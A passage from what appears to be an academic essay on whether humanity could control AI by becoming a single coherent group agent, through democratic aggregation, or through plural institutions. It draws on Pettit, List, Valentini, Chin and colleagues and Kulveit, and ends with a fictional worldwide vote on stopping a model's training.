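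Pettit's description of group agents also partly supports the centralizer. His argument assumes for simplicity that all members vote on everything, but he admits that few real groups work like that. Most let the full assembly vote on general matters and leave the rest to committees and officers. In some, the members are largely passive, and the officers need only keep them content. Pettit still counts passive members as endorsing what the group does, as long as they could leave or object and everyone knows it. He also allows a group to give some members full powers to resolve its inconsistencies. By this standard, a small council could resolve the contradictions in humanity's judgments, and the rest of humanity would count as endorsing its work if they knew they could object or leave but didn't.

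But this standard is much weaker for humanity than for a trade union, because people can't resign from humanity the way members can resign from a union whose decisions they dislike. The endorsement would depend entirely on people's power to object, and it would be worth very little if the council could ignore their objections.

The central body in the argument also does several jobs that different bodies could do. One could propose the questions, another could judge whether a new decision fits the record, and many could carry the decision out. Anyone could keep a copy of the record and check it. States routinely divide such work. In *Dispersing Power within the State*, Pettit defends what he calls a polycentric system, in which several centres of power check one another. He rejects the charges that such a system deprives a legal system of the centre of sovereignty it needs, weakens democratic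 control, and causes gridlock. A Princeton Alumni Weekly piece on Pettit's book *The State* (2023) describes a well-functioning state as unified enough to make its laws determinate but decentralized enough to guard against danger.

The comparison with states seriously weakens the claim that coherence requires concentrated power, but it does less to weaken the claim that coherence requires a single binding authority. However widely a state divides its power, its people usually share rules about which decision prevails when its institutions disagree. Citizens cannot choose whether to obey the parliament or the supreme court as it suits them. Humanity would need similar rules for any decisions about AI that had to be consistent, although the rules could link many institutions without placing one office above them. Bostrom's moral code shows that coherence is possible in principle without even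 this much central authority, but a code would have trouble with new cases, and AI is likely to produce many.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes to build collective decision-making into many points in the development and deployment of AI systems, as a technical complement to regulation. This would spread control widely rather than concentrate it in a global body. A centralizer could fairly ask what would keep decisions made at so many points consistent. A central body could do this, but common rules might too.

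Enforcement is harder to assess. A group can act only through people, and Pettit insists that the person always has priority over the group, in that each official decides whether to act in the group's name. Pettit (2023) therefore lists the acquiescence of individuals among the elements of group agency. This gives members some protection, because a central authority that overrides too many of them too often will run out of people willing to carry out its orders. If the authority could use AI systems to enforce its decisions, it would depend less on that willingness. Kulveit and colleagues fear this change in existing states. A central authority set up to control AI might therefore be most dangerous if it relied on AI to do its work.

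### Who decides that humanity should reason as one?

In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Townsend (2013) raises a different objection, arguing that Pettit's account of how a group becomes an agent is circular. Pettit says that a collection of people becomes an agent by collectivizing reason. But deciding to collectivize reason looks like something only an agent could do.

Townsend first examines the pressure that supposedly pushes people into becoming a single agent. He imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of two programmes. Two of them want this, but a majority opposes dropping the first programme and a majority opposes dropping the second. Their answers have the same pattern as the judges' votes, yet nothing has gone wrong. The viewers disagree, and the station has to decide the schedule. Calling the judges' votes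 irrational seems to assume that the court is already a single agent, with a duty to be consistent that the three viewers lack.

Pettit can answer that the judges share a purpose, which requires only a *joint intention*, not a group agent. In a joint intention, each person intends that they achieve something together and intends to do their part, partly because they believe that the others intend the same, and all of them are aware of this. Townsend grants that this may explain where the pressure comes from. He notes that if the three viewers bought the station together, the contradiction would become their own problem.

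Most people are like the viewers when it comes to AI. They have opinions about it, but companies and governments make the decisions. It would be a remarkable achievement in itself for billions of people to form a joint intention to control AI. Without that intention, humanity would feel no pressure to be consistent, even if it badly needed to be.

Townsend's main objection concerns the next stage, in which the members set up procedures to keep the group consistent. He argues that people cannot jointly intend to collectivize reason, because in doing so they would stop acting as individual agents and become parts of the group's machinery. He compares this to wanting to discover by accident that one's partner is having an affair. A person can wish for that but cannot intend it, because a discovery they tried to bring about would not be an accident. Townsend credits the philosopher O'Madagain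 with a further objection to procedures that take questions in a fixed order. Someone has to choose the order, and if the group chooses it, the group must already have a way of making decisions. Hegel raised a similar puzzle about politics when he asked who is to frame a people's constitution.

In practice, the founders of a global body would have to settle who votes, on which questions, in what order, and what happens when the results conflict. No worldwide procedure exists for this, and if the founders held a vote, they would first need a rule for that vote. A few powerful states would probably draw up the first rules. In the power grid example, those states could arrange the questions to decide in advance which majorities would lose. Power could then be concentrated when the body was founded, even if it was perfectly democratic afterwards.

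Still, the circle is probably not vicious. The founders need not be a group agent, because separate agents can act together once to set up a procedure, as the strangers on the beach formed a chain without becoming a club. Many founders of a global body would be states, which can already make and keep commitments. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew directly out of world wars, when many governments suddenly had a strong reason to act together. Pettit's answer to the regress of rules is that some rules in every group hold simply because the members follow them and nobody contests them. No group can vote on every procedure it uses, including the procedure for voting on procedures.

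Townsend's claim that people cannot intend to become part of a group's machinery also seems too strong. A judge who follows a precedent she would have decided differently does so on purpose and for her own reasons. If Pettit is right that the individual always decides whether to act for the group, the judge remains an agent throughout.

Townsend suggests a repair in which the members of a group jointly ask a wider community to treat them as an agent, and become one when it does. This is awkward for humanity as a whole, because nobody would be left outside to recognize it. But it could work in stages if some states founded a body and others recognized it before joining. The outside states could demand changes to the body's rules as a condition of recognizing it, and the founders would have good reason to listen while they still needed that recognition.

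## The view that humanity could become a coherent agent by democratic means

Majority voting on separate questions keeps humanity's decisions about AI consistent if people's opinions differ only in certain ways. The argument for a central authority assumed that only a whole-agenda procedure could do this. In *Can there be a global demos?*, List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) build on this exception to make the most developed case for a democratic humanity-level agent. They ask what the world's population would have to be like for democratic institutions to turn it into an agent, and conclude that it could meet those conditions, at least on some issues.

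### What makes a population a people

Sceptics about global democracy often object that there is no global *demos*, or people. They may mean that humanity has no shared identity or that it could never make decisions together, and List and Koenig-Archibugi separate these complaints. Some theorists would include in a demos everyone affected by a decision, while others would include only those who share a culture or identity. List and Koenig-Archibugi lean towards including everyone affected, which makes all of humanity a candidate demos on global issues. But choosing the members doesn't ensure that they can act together, because they may be so divided that nobody could say what they want as a group.

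Their definition therefore requires that a demos be a population picked out by the right membership rule, and also that democratic institutions could in principle turn it into a state-like group agent. They use "democratic" in a minimal sense borrowed from the political scientist Robert Dahl. The members must be political equals, have real opportunities to take part and to understand the issues, and control the agenda.

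A population can pass this test without being an agent yet, as long as it could become one under circumstances that are feasible from where it is now. In List and Koenig-Archibugi's view, the population of a stable democracy passes easily, while that of Yugoslavia failed as the country fell apart. The population of the European Union has moved closer to passing as European institutions have developed. Passing the test establishes only that the population itself would not be the obstacle to a global body. Who would found such a body, and whether anyone will, remain open questions.

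A population can also have this capacity on some issues and lack it on others. Londoners may be one people in running London but not in religion. Humanity might likewise be one people on a few dangerous uses of AI but not on taxation.

### Coherence and cohesion

List and Koenig-Archibugi think a population needs two things in practice. *External coherence* means that a democratic standard, such as majority rule, gives the population consistent attitudes on the issues it has to decide. *Internal cohesion* means that its members agree enough, and in the right way, to accept and carry out the group's decisions.

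They illustrate both with a simplified example about climate change, in which the world's population falls into three blocs of roughly equal size.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 (including many Europeans) | All countries cut emissions | Only rich countries cut | No country cuts |
| Bloc 2 (including some of the world's poor) | Only rich countries cut | No country cuts | All countries cut |
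| Bloc 3 (including conservative climate sceptics) | No country cuts | All countries cut | Only rich countries cut |

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer cuts by all countries to cuts by rich countries alone. Blocs 1 and 2 prefer cuts by rich countries alone to no cuts. But blocs 2 and 3 prefer no cuts to cuts by all countries. This is Condorcet's cycle again. Every policy loses to one of the others, so the question of what humanity wants has no answer.

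Suppose bloc 2 grows faster than the others until it contains more than half of the world's population. Its ranking is then the majority's ranking, and the cycle disappears. But the three blocs still disagree exactly as they did before, so getting them to act together may be no easier. A consistent majority is not enough, which is why List and Koenig-Archibugi also require internal cohesion.

A cohesive people does not need *substantive agreement*, meaning the same attitudes, on every issue, since well-functioning democracies contain plenty of disagreement. List and Koenig-Archibugi suspect that people need substantive agreement only on some fundamental matters, such as basic rights or the constitution. On other matters, they think a people needs something closer to *meta-agreement*, in which members may disagree about which option is best but agree on what the issue is about and how the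 options are positioned relative to one another. Someone on the losing side can then recognize the outcome as a compromise between her position and other people's, which gives her a reason to accept it. This is a plausible guess about political psychology, and List and Koenig-Archibugi admit that confirming it would take extensive research.

### When opinions fit on a line

Meta-agreement is hard to observe, but it should make people's rankings of the options *single-peaked*, a pattern the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if all the options can be placed on one line so that each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The line could run from urban to rural or from secular to religious, but it has to be the same line for everyone.

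Black proved that majority preferences cannot form a cycle if individual preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on her left as on her right. If somebody proposes an option to the left of her favourite, she and everyone to her right will vote against it, and together they are a majority. An option to the right of her favourite loses for the same reason.

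In the climate example, the obvious way to order the options on a line is cuts by all countries, cuts by rich countries alone, and no cuts. Blocs 1 and 2 fit this line, but bloc 3 does not, because its members like the middle option least. With three options, a ranking fits a line unless it puts the middle option last. Each option here comes last for one of the blocs, so no order fits all three blocs.

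Few real populations fit a line perfectly, so List and Koenig-Archibugi propose measuring how close they come. *Proximity to single-peakedness* is the largest share of the population whose preferences all fit the same line. Suppose 40 out of 100 people belong to bloc 1, 35 to bloc 2 and 25 to bloc 3. The line above fits 75 of them, and no other line fits more, so the score is 0.75. The majorities still form a cycle: cuts by all beat cuts by the rich 65 to 35, cuts by the rich beat no cuts 75 to 25, and no cuts beat cuts by all 60 to 40.

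Then suppose that the blocs talk, and 20 members of bloc 3 decide that if there must be cuts, as few countries as possible should make them. They now rank cuts by the rich second instead of last. The score rises to 0.95, and cuts by the rich beat cuts by all 55 to 45 and no cuts 75 to 25. There is no longer a cycle, even though nobody has changed their first choice.

List and Koenig-Archibugi compare the measure to a simple medical test, which can suggest that a patient has a condition but can't prove it. Their example shows one way the measure can mislead. If the blocs are equal, the score is about 0.67. If bloc 2 grows to 52 people out of 100 and the others shrink to 24 each, the score rises to 0.76, even though the disagreement is the same as before. The measure therefore partly reflects how large the biggest blocs are. With three options, moreover, 0.67 is the worst possible score, though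 it may sound like a fair amount of agreement. The score can't fall below two-thirds because at least one option comes last for no more than a third of the people, and a line with that option in the middle fits everyone who doesn't rank it last.

Supporters of this view hope that discussion will raise the score. The political scientist William Riker, a sceptic about the "general will", accepted that a common view of the political dimension would guarantee a consistent majority. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) found that scores rose when citizens deliberated in organized polls.

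### The International Criminal Court

List and Koenig-Archibugi's evidence that something similar can happen worldwide is the creation of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Attempts to create such a court failed during the Cold War. In 1991 the UN General Assembly asked for a draft treaty, and states negotiated formally from 1995 until a conference in Rome in the summer of 1998.

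The "Like-Minded" group of states wanted a strong court that could prosecute people without permission from the states concerned or the UN Security Council. Its second choice was a court under the Security Council, which, with the Council's backing, would catch more criminals than a weak court. A second group, the "conservative" states, wanted a weak court or none because they feared that great powers would use it against weaker countries. For the same reason, they preferred a strong independent court to one under the Security Council. A third group, the "restrictive" states, wanted the Security Council in charge. They ranked a strong court last because it might indict their own soldiers on foreign missions.

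If any two groups together formed a majority, these rankings would produce a cycle. The Like-Minded and conservative states would choose a strong court over a subordinate one. The Like-Minded and restrictive states would choose a subordinate court over a weak one, and the conservative and restrictive states would choose a weak court over a strong one. Because each court would lose to one of the others, an early vote could have defeated every proposal.

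But in July 1998, 120 governments voted for the statute, 7 voted against it and 21 abstained. The court it created was close to what the Like-Minded group had wanted. List and Koenig-Archibugi attribute this mainly to the many states that had taken no clear position at first and gradually sided with the group. Scholars of the negotiations credit deliberation with much of this shift. The Like-Minded states made little or no use of threats or rewards. They organized regional conferences, and campaigning organizations gave small delegations legal advice, translated documents for free and told them what other delegations wanted. By the start of the Rome conference, more than 800 organizations had joined a coalition in favour of the court.

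The case shows that a deadlock among states need not last, but it is weaker evidence about humanity as a whole. List and Koenig-Archibugi had no worldwide polls on the options, so they used governments as a proxy for their publics, which they acknowledge is very imperfect. The proxy is especially doubtful where citizens cannot vote their government out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* estimates that only about half of all states are democratic. Each state also had one vote, so the count does not measure how much of the world's population or power was on the side of the statute. That would matter a great deal in a vote on AI, where a few states could ruin an agreement by staying out.

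The cycle is also partly conjecture, because delegates usually stated only their first choice, and List and Koenig-Archibugi inferred the rest of their preferences from the delegates' arguments. Deliberation doesn't fully explain the outcome either. The conference chair assembled a single package that included concessions to worried delegations, and a different chair might have got a different result. The final vote is evidence of growing substantive agreement, since so many states came to support the same kind of court. But it doesn't show whether the states that still disagreed had come to see the issue in the same way, which is what meta-agreement requires.

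List and Koenig-Archibugi present the case as an illustration, and it is a favourable one because hardly anyone defends genocide. The states were arguing about how to respond to an acknowledged evil. Agreement on advanced AI would be harder to reach, because people disagree about whether it is dangerous at all.

### From preferences to judgments

The discussion so far has been about preferences among options, but the discursive dilemma is about judgments on connected propositions. A population could have single-peaked preferences about climate policy and still contradict itself when it votes on the reasons for a policy.

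List (2002), in *Two concepts of agreement*, adapts Black's idea to judgments and calls the resulting condition *unidimensional alignment*. He orders the people along a line instead of the options. Their judgments are aligned if they can be ordered so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. The dividing point can differ from one proposition to the next. With an odd number of people, the person in the middle is in the majority on every proposition, so the group's judgments are the same as hers and are consistent if hers are.

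The three judges in the contract case cannot form such a line. Judge A alone denies the breach, Judge B alone denies that the contract was valid, and Judge C alone finds the defendant liable. Anyone who is alone on a question has to stand at one of the line's two ends, and three judges cannot all do that.

The same is true of the three blocs that had to vote on a reserve of human operators for the power grids. Bloc C thought people did not need to be able to run the grids without AI, but that only a reserve would make this possible. If it changed its mind on the second point, the blocs would line up in the order A, B, C. The assembly would decide that people must be able to run the grids without AI, that a reserve is not the only way to ensure this, and that it should not pay for one. These are bloc B's judgments, and they are consistent. The assembly could reach them by voting on each question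 separately, without a whole-agenda procedure.

List argues that alignment could result from meta-agreement. If everyone sees a set of questions in terms of one scale, such as how much caution AI calls for, each person might accept a proposition once their position passes a certain point. This works well for questions of value or policy but is less convincing for agendas that mix values with facts, as most agendas about AI would. Bloc C's belief about backup systems concerns engineering, and there is no reason it should change just because bloc C worries less about AI than the others do. People do sometimes choose their factual beliefs to match their politics, which would make their judgments easier to align, but a group that became consistent this way would hardly be better at controlling AI.

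There is also much less evidence about judgments than about preferences. When List wrote, nobody had tested whether deliberation aligns people's judgments, or whether realistic, complicated cases of alignment ever occur.

List also considers the objection that using a voting rule that works only when opinions fall into the right pattern is reckless, like building a house that stands only in good conditions. He replies that every house stands only under certain conditions. British builders don't prepare for massive earthquakes because these are so unlikely in Britain, while Californian builders have to meet stricter standards. Likewise, a voting rule is acceptable if the patterns of opinion that would make it fail are unlikely enough, and deliberation before the vote might make them even less likely.

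The reply is reasonable, but it depends on knowing how likely the answers are to conflict. Builders have records of past earthquakes, but no comparable record exists of what billions of people think about connected questions on AI. A global body that voted on each question separately would therefore be wise to have a rule ready for when the answers conflicted. Such a rule would be a whole-agenda procedure, though the body might seldom need it.

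### Is meta-agreement really easier to reach?

In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) argue that meta-agreement may be more demanding than agreement on what to do, although it appeals because it seems less demanding. For deliberation to produce single-peaked preferences through meta-agreement, people first have to settle on one dimension, then agree where each option lies on it and rank the options by their distance from their favourite.

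The dimension also has to connect two opposing values. If everyone cared only about productivity and agreed on which policies were productive, they would all rank the policies the same way and have nothing to disagree about. For people to disagree along one dimension, some have to favour productivity and others something they all regard as its opposite, such as fairness. They must also agree on what both words mean and on the facts about each policy. Yet people in politics often share a goal and argue about how to reach it. For example, two governments could both want AI to be safe but disagree about whether publishing the inner workings of powerful models makes it safer.

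By contrast, people can agree on a policy without agreeing on what it is for. Ottonelli and Porello point out that liberals and several kinds of feminists have supported gender quotas in the name of equality while meaning different things by the word. They think that forcing everyone to see an issue in the same terms would be worse for pluralism than agreement on a policy. It could also turn differences into direct opposition and make people who think about the issue in another way look irrational. Bloc 3 in the climate example could be misjudged in this way, since its members may rationally care about both how heavy the burden is and how widely countries share it.

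This objection weakens the case for internal cohesion more than the case for external coherence. As List notes, preferences can be single-peaked even if people don't think about the issue in the same terms, and Black's theorem still applies when the pattern is accidental. A population can also avoid cycles when many of its members don't fit the line, as the five remaining dissenters in bloc 3 show. But List and Koenig-Archibugi also rely on shared terms to explain why the losing side would accept a result, and that explanation fails if the pattern is accidental.

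People could fill some of the gap by agreeing on a policy for different reasons, as the legislators who wanted to protect a habitat could. List discusses this kind of agreement under John Rawls's term "overlapping consensus". It could be enough for a clear ban on AI control of nuclear weapons. It would help less when somebody had to decide whether a new early-warning system broke the ban, because the supporters' different reasons could lead them to different answers.

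Deliberation can also make group preferences irrational. In computer simulations reported in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021), this tended to happen when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, whether or not they reached meta-agreement. Real people may not behave like the simulated participants, but strong bias is fairly common in arguments about AI.

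### Whether a global people is possible, and when

In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, Valentini defends global democracy as an ideal but is more pessimistic than List and Koenig-Archibugi about the present. She thinks an ideal is worth pursuing if it would be good, nobody has shown it to be impossible, and people could reach it without excessive moral harm. She then examines four things sceptics might mean when they say global democracy is impossible without a global demos.

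They might mean that no decisions concern everyone, so that global democracy would serve no purpose. Valentini replies that border controls restrict the freedom of people everywhere and that climate change affects everyone. Some people have much more at stake than others, as Maldivians do in climate policy, but she thinks democracy can allow for this by giving people a say in proportion to their stakes.

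Or they might mean that the world's population could not make global democracy work now. Valentini agrees, because she thinks democracy requires trust, some common interests and a shared commitment to principles such as individual rights, and that the world has too little of these even for a body that deals with one issue. She imagines a democratic climate organization that has to act because Bangladesh and the Maldives are about to disappear under the sea. It considers a proposal to hold polluters responsible, which would oblige the United States to take in millions of refugees. Valentini finds it almost unthinkable that the proposal would pass, and expects that the United States would ignore it if it did.

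This is a serious problem for a body meant to control AI, because its most important decisions would bind the states with the strongest AI industries. But it doesn't quite contradict List and Koenig-Archibugi. They ask whether humanity could become able to govern itself under achievable conditions, while Valentini asks whether a global democracy would work if it were set up today. The Criminal Court's supporters, for example, faced deeply divided states at the start but had a large majority a few years later.

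The remaining claims are that a global people could never exist, or that creating one would require too much sacrifice. Sceptics doubt that people can feel solidarity with the whole world, agree on enough across so many cultures, or follow global politics. Valentini answers that citizens of large democracies share a state with millions of strangers, and that Canada and India have stayed democratic despite deep cultural divisions. She adds that global parties could simplify complicated issues for voters, and that members of the European Parliament already vote by party more than by country. She concedes that the world is far larger and more diverse than any of these examples.

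The worry about moral costs is that peoples have formed by fighting a common oppressor, so a global people might need a global tyrant first. Valentini sees no reason why a people could form only in this way. She cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who argues that shared threats to security have repeatedly driven separate communities to accept a common government. AI could be such a threat, but it would unite people only if they agreed that it was one.

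Valentini's replies achieve her aim of showing that nobody has proved global democracy impossible. A plan for controlling AI needs more than that, because people would need some positive reason to expect it to work, and to work in time. Rushing could make matters worse. Valentini takes seriously the warning that a global democracy without a people behind it would be unstable and could weaken the national democracies that already function. She therefore recommends first strengthening international law and making powerful institutions more open to criticism. That would be slow. Even the International Criminal Court, a single institution with a narrow task, took seven years from the UN's request for a draft to the vote in Rome.

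## The view that humanity can keep control without being one agent

Humanity may be able to keep control of AI without becoming one people or one agent. Control could come from many separate groups that run their own affairs and stop one another from doing too much damage. Nobody would then have to work out what humanity as a whole wants, so majority judgments could not contradict one another at that level.

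### What control requires

Chin and colleagues' account of control fits this view well, though they do not set out to defend it. They count reliably achieving one's goals as control only if the outcome was not inevitable. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun would rise whatever people did. A lottery winner does not control the draw either, because luck is not reliable. By this definition, people could be in control without commanding AI systems directly, as long as they could still get what they care about.

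Chin and colleagues think anything in control must meet four requirements. One is the ability to set goals and change them when circumstances change. For example, if a road closes, a delivery company has to find another route, delay the delivery or cancel it. A deadlocked parliament fails this requirement because it cannot choose anything.

It also needs a working *control loop*, which means it must sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and check again. The loop can fail at any stage. For example, a bus company that counts only passengers who use its app may cut routes that elderly people depend on.

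The next concept is *requisite variety*, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's term for having enough different responses to deal with whatever happens. A heater that can keep a house warm in an ordinary winter but not in a blizzard lacks it, as does a thermostat that measures the temperature only once a year.

Finally, the goals of the parts must be aligned well enough with those of the whole, though only where they affect each other. The delivery company needs its driver to arrive on time, but it doesn't matter whether he is learning the guitar.

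None of this requires a single decision-maker. Mathematicians work in many countries, mostly without meeting, and nobody gave their field an official goal, yet it keeps producing new theorems. Chin and colleagues also point out that enforcing alignment usually reduces variety. If the delivery company dictated every turn, its drivers would be less able to get around a blocked street. The best argument for plurality is probably that a central authority holding everyone to one consistent plan for AI might be slower to notice and correct a mistake than many groups trying different things.

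### How well humanity meets the requirements

Chin and colleagues think humanity's goals mostly emerge from culture, markets and competition between ideas. But they also see some processes for choosing goals deliberately, such as those behind the United Nations' development goals and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. They suggest that the slowness of these processes may even be an advantage, since it gives people time to check whether a new goal is good for them. That is less reassuring if AI changes society faster than these processes can respond.

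The ban on ozone-destroying chemicals is their example of a complete control loop. It supports the view that humanity can keep control without being one agent, because governments achieved the ban by treaty, without a world authority over them.

Chin and colleagues compare humanity's plurality, the source of its variety, to a diverse ecosystem, where some species do well in conditions that harm others. But they warn that AI is eroding the protection this variety provides. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the market in which businesses pay to connect their software to large language models. The companies' models were trained on overlapping data and share many blind spots. If a hundred ministries asked the same model for advice, they could all make the same mistake at once, so counting governments would overstate how plural humanity was.

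Chin and colleagues suggest a remedy modelled on banking regulation. After the financial crisis of 2008, international bodies sorted the most important banks into five classes, with stricter capital requirements for the higher classes. They keep the top class empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. AI companies could likewise face heavier duties as more of society came to depend on them. National regulators apply the banking rules, so such a scheme does not need a world government.

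Alignment is harder to judge, because AI can influence what people want. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Turning on the site's algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they switched back to a chronological feed. This is a problem for every view of how humanity should control AI. A democratic humanity-level agent would also follow its members' opinions, including any that an algorithm had shifted.

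Chin and colleagues allow observers to infer a group's goals from its behaviour, as they do for mathematics. This is a problem because an observer could then describe almost any future as achieving humanity's goals, even one that people had drifted into and never wanted.

### When it helps to call a group an agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a stricter test. A group counts as an agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. The group does not need a leader or even a shared objective, and the paper's examples include a jazz ensemble and a school of fish avoiding a predator. But the prediction must be able to fail, because anything can be described as pursuing a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well, and such a description predicts nothing.

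The test avoids an old philosophical dispute, which Fourie (2026) summarizes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. List holds that social science could not make sense of firms, courts and states without treating them as agents. The philosopher Velasquez objects that only people really have intentions, and that groups have only "as-if" intentions. As-if intentions are enough to predict what a group will do.

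Jørgensen and colleagues test their criterion on a simulated world of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen has a view on how much their own country should pollute and dislikes pollution worldwide. The countries vote on their pollution levels, and the researchers then change the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might. They check whether a simple model that treats each country as one agent with its own goal can predict the new pollution levels, and compare it with a baseline that always predicts the old levels.

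Whether it helps to treat these countries as agents depends on how they vote. When the median voter's choice won, the simple model's errors were 88.6% smaller than the baseline's. They were 95.0% smaller under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which citizens report how much each outcome is worth to them and pay for any loss their report causes others. But when a random draw decided whose preference counted, the model did 9.3% worse than the baseline. The researchers present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simple assumptions over realistic ones.

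Passing the test is not a sign of good government. A country with one permanent ruler might be very predictable, unlike one that picked a new decision-maker at random for each decision. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* proposes a similar test and notes that a larger agent can gain agency at the expense of the agents that make it up. So humanity could become more of an agent while most people had less say.

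The simulation also shows how a world can contain agents without being an agent itself. Each country cares about world pollution only because of the harm it suffers itself. In a hypothetical example, five identical countries each gain 12 points per unit of their own pollution, but lose the square of their own pollution and a fifth of the square of the world's total. If each country does what is best for itself given what the others do, each pollutes 3 units and scores 36 − 9 − 45 = −18. If each polluted only 1 unit, each would score 12 − 1 − 5 = 6.

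The countries could reach the better result through a treaty, without merging into one agent. But each would gain by breaking the treaty while the others kept it. Separate countries can solve such problems, as they did with the ozone layer, if they can detect and penalize cheating.

### Influence without a common will

If humanity is not an agent, something else must explain why large institutions have served people at all. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is largely because these institutions needed people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and for over a century around 60% of national income has gone to workers. People can buy coffee without anyone directing the whole system, because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and the buyers earn their own money by doing work that others want.

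States have similarly depended on educated workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. A weaker safeguard applied to culture, where beliefs that badly harmed their communities tended to disappear when those communities lost out to others.

This supports the plural view as an account of the past, since people gained much of their influence without forming a common will. But Kulveit and colleagues claim only that these systems have been "fairly aligned" with human preferences, and acknowledge that the same systems have produced genocide. Mutual dependence also gives more influence to people whose work is hard to replace.

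The same explanation suggests a worse future, because AI could end this dependence. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, are a partial precedent. They need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. But even these states need human soldiers and police, and AI could eventually replace many of them too.

### Choices that nobody adds up

The most serious objection to the plural view is that if humanity never decides anything as a whole, it never chooses the combined result of its small handovers of control to AI, and it may be unable to reverse them.

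An organization can often reverse a single decision to delegate work to AI. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Service quality later fell, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff. Chin and colleagues recommend that organizations introduce AI in small, reversible steps and have a fallback plan.

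Klarna could change course because there were still people to hire. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills once AI seems likely to replace them, even before it does. If a whole profession shrank this way, one employer could not rebuild it. People can learn customer service fairly quickly, but training a surgeon takes many years and requires surgeons who can teach.

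A group that doesn't keep track of its choices is also open to exploitation. Suppose three regional authorities share a power network, and any two can change how it works. They could leave decisions to human staff, to an AI system that staff can overrule, or to the same system with auditors checking afterwards.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Staff decide | Staff can overrule AI | Auditors check AI |
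| South | Staff can overrule AI | Auditors check AI | Staff decide |
| West | Auditors check AI | Staff decide | Staff can overrule AI |

North wants as much human control as possible. South thinks the network would cost too much to run without AI. West wants somebody to be clearly responsible, so it dislikes the shared arrangement most.

At the start, staff can overrule the AI. The AI's supplier offers to return all decisions to the staff in exchange for a small permission, such as access to more of the network's data. North and West accept. A year later, the supplier offers to put the AI in charge, with auditors, in exchange for another small permission, and South and West accept. It then offers to restore the staff's power to overrule the AI in exchange for a third permission, and North and South accept.

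The network is back where it started, but the company has three new permissions and can begin again. Each authority voted for two of the three changes, but all three authorities would have rejected the changes as a package, because it gave them nothing. Economists call this a "money pump" when the victim loses money.

The trick works only if the authorities judge each offer on its own. They could prevent it by refusing to reopen a decision for ten years, or by cancelling the permissions whenever the arrangement changed. Either rule requires much less than a common will, but the authorities would have to keep a shared record and follow the rule even when a majority wanted to break it, which would be a small step towards being a group agent.

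Outsiders can also exploit gaps between institutions that never vote together. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes. They think AI systems might be better than people at finding these gaps.

### Blocking, correcting and leaving

Defenders of the plural view can reply that people don't have to choose the overall outcome to limit it. They can block a harmful step, correct it afterwards, or leave for something better. Workers strike, consumers boycott companies, and soldiers refuse orders. These people may want very different futures, but if enough of them refuse the same thing, it stops. In the power network, the company's trick would have failed at the first offer if each authority had been able to block a change. But the authorities would then have been stuck with their original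 arrangement, even if it had been a bad one.

This is a good reply as long as refusing hurts somebody. A strike has little force if AI can do the strikers' work, and soldiers can't restrain a government by refusing orders if it can use autonomous weapons instead. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a state predict and prevent protests. People could lose the power that made their objections matter even if they kept every legal right to object.

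Correcting one institution can also weaken people's influence over another. If AI took most jobs, governments could tax its profits and support everyone who had lost their income. But citizens would then have less leverage over the government, because they would depend on it for money and it would no longer need their taxes.

Leaving an AI system helps only if there is a better alternative. A business that distrusts one AI supplier can switch to another, but this achieves little if both suppliers' models have the same faults. A country can stay out of AI altogether, but it would give up the economic benefits. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries did this, the most powerful economies might end up in the states where people had the least influence.

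Blocking works least well against competition. A union may stop one factory from automating, but the factory's rivals can still automate and take its customers. To slow the whole process, many companies and countries would have to hold back together, and keep holding back when it became expensive. Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI's influence would depend on international coordination of this kind, and that even then the limits would mostly give people more time.

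## Whether deciding questions together concentrates power

Countries that wanted to limit AI together would have to make connected decisions and keep them consistent. On a richly connected agenda, they could not rely on separate majority votes to do this. Some alternative procedures end up putting a few people in charge, but others do not, contrary to what a centralizer would say. The differences are easiest to see when each procedure is applied to the same votes.

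### An invented vote on stopping a model

Suppose a company is training a powerful AI model and the whole world votes on three propositions. The case and its numbers are fictional.

- P: The model is dangerous.
- Q: Its safeguards are inadequate.
- C: Training must stop.

Everyone agrees that training must stop if and only if P and Q are both true.

| Share of voters | P | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|
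| 35% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | Yes | No | No |
| 20% | No | Yes | No |
| 15% | No | No | No |
| Total in favour | 65% | 55% | 35% |

Majorities accept P and Q but reject C, which is a contradiction.

Only four sets of answers are consistent: yes to everything, yes to P alone, yes to Q alone, and no to everything. Training stops only under the first. Each set overrules at least one majority, so any procedure that answers all three questions consistently does too.

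### Voting on the reasons or on the outcome

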